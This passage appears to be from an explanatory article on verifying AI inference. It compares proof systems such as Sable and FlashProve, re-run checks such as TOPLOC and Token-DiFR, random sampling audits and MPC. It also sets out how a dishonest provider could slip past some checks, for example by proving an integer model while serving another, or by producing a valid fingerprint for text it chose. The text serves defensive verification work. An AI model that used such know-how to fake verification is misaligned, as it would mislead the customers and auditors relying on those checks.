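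| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU | 134.8 mebibytes | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 225 seconds on one H100 | 18.78 megabytes per request | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 mebibytes | 0.01 seconds on a CPU |

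FlashProve's speed depends on proving requests in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. At the slower rate, a customer who sends one 1,024-token request would wait about a minute. The provider also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

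According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), verifying a proof takes little computing, and generating one is the bottleneck. Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider could reduce this by proving a random 1% of its replies, which would add about 72% to its computing. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which seems affordable for a medical or legal question but not for every line of casual chat.

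Re-running a computation can be faster than verifying a proof of it. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long to generate as the tokens themselves, so the computation behind the 92.5-second proof takes about two seconds on the same GPU. A checker with that GPU and the weights could repeat it in less time than one CPU core would need to verify the proof. The proof is more useful to a checker without a GPU, or as evidence that someone may need to check years later.

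### What an inference proof covers

A proof needs an exact calculation, but providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers and can give different results on different machines. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg also has to keep every number in the calculation below a prime of about two billion, because larger numbers wrap around. In the hospitals' arithmetic modulo 101, for example, 129 wraps around to 28, and a dishonest prover could use such a match to pass off a wrong result.

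The integer version differs slightly from the original model. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, the two had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. This probably overstates the difference, because many of the disagreements may be between near-equal choices, and the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But if a provider serves the original and proves the integer version, the proof doesn't cover the model that wrote the answer.

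Song's design leaves the provider's normal floating-point system unchanged. It produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tried. However, Song has not yet proved that the fastest version hides everything it should.

The systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof covers one token by default, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, in which a model picks among likely tokens, and it accepts replies that the provider has cut short. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the stopping rule. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits only open models.

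Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. The proofs don't cover the fast C++ verifier that people would normally use, although it gave the same result as the formally verified one on every test. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

All these proofs refer to a fingerprint of the weights, and somebody has to establish which model the fingerprint belongs to. Anyone can compute Sable's fingerprint if its weights are published. With a closed model, the provider could commit to a weak model and correctly prove that the weak model ran. But if an outside evaluator has tested a model with the same fingerprint, customers can confirm that they are getting the model the evaluator tested.

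### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Re-running a computation to check its output is difficult because two runs often give different results, even when both are done honestly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

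GPUs split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which the numbers are added can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one wins, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

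Software that fixes the order of additions can make results identical on the same type of hardware, so the checker can require an exact match. Across different GPUs, the checker usually needs a tolerance. The checker runs the provider's whole reply through the model and checks each token given the ones before it, rather than generating a new reply, so one harmless difference can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is often three to five times faster than generating the tokens, because the model can process many of them at once.

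### Setting the tolerance

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, compares the model's internal values. For every 32 tokens, the provider compresses the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker recomputes the values and accepts small differences. The TOPLOC paper reports no false positives or false negatives in its tests, but it used one threshold for all models. Karvonen and colleagues found that threshold too coarse to detect small changes such as quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits to save money).

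Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR needs only the reply and the random seed. A model picks a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise and choosing the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise, and more than 98% of their tokens match. When they differ, the checker calculates

δ = (checker's total for its own choice) − (checker's total for the provider's token)

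For example, if the checker's totals are 8.31 for "Tuesday" and 8.29 for "Thursday", a provider that chose "Thursday" gets a δ of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider instead chose a token with a total of 5.10, δ is 3.21, which is much more suspicious. The checker caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest machines.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, using two types of GPU. They judged the methods at a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows roughly how many tokens Token-DiFR needed to separate honest from faulty runs almost perfectly.

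| Fault | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 300 in the best results |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 for the two 8-billion-parameter models |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 for the same two models |
| Randomness setting of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for the largest model on mixed GPUs |

The last result shows that a wide tolerance can miss small faults. Honest runs vary more when the checker accepts results from several types of GPU, and a small fault can fall within that variation. Matching the provider's hardware and software solved this problem in the tests. At a 1% false alarm rate, a checker that tests 10,000 honest batches will wrongly flag about 100 of them, so a failed test should lead to a closer look before any penalty.

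A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But a match shows only that the text and the values belong together, so a provider could write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and produce a perfect fingerprint. The method is therefore good at catching providers that want to save money, since faking a match would still require running the expensive model, but bad at catching one that wants to plant a false answer.

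### How often random checks catch a cheat

Suppose a provider delivers 100 outputs and the checker re-runs a random five. If one output is false, the chance of catching it is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. If 50 are false, the checker misses them only when all five picks happen to be honest:

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 2.8%

The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 97.2%. If the checker instead gave each output an independent 5% chance of a re-run, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92.3%, because the checker would sometimes pick very few outputs or none.

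Both figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false output. They also assume that the provider has committed to all 100 outputs before it knows which five the checker will pick. Otherwise it could compute those five correctly and cheat on the rest.

Sampling is therefore a good defence against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model. Even a provider that falsifies one output in every 100 has a 99.4% chance of being caught over 100 such batches. Sampling is much less useful against a single high-stakes falsification, such as one fraudulent payment, because the checker would have to re-run 95 of 100 outputs for a 95% chance of catching the false one.

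Penalties help when the provider mainly wants money. If a false output has a 5% chance of being detected, the fine must exceed 20 times the gain from it to make cheating unprofitable. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with outside computers that its developers didn't trust. They used TOPLOC to check the outputs, sometimes on a random sample, and they rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones. A checker could audit work up to 100 times faster than the provider produced it.

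Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling, because they say full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. FlashProve has since cut that to about a minute for a much larger model, but sampling is still far faster.

### When the parties won't show each other their data or model

An ordinary re-run doesn't work if the parties must keep the prompt, the reply or the weights secret from each other, because the checker needs all three. They could give everything to an outside checker they both trust, but many rivals have no such checker.

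A zero-knowledge proof works well when one party already holds all the secrets. A company can prove that a payment follows its own confidential rules, and a provider can prove to a customer which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. But the prover normally has to see everything that goes into the computation. With FlashProve, for example, the customer can't see the model, but the provider can still see the customer's prompt.

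If a hospital won't reveal its patients' scans and a company won't reveal its diagnostic model, they need MPC, with added checks if either might cheat. An MPC protocol with public commitments, like the one Wang and colleagues used to classify tumours, also lets outsiders verify the result. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that methods for keeping data private during inference can also make the inference verifiable with little extra computation. If that holds for MPC, a hospital that already needs it to protect its scans would need little extra computation to check which model ran.
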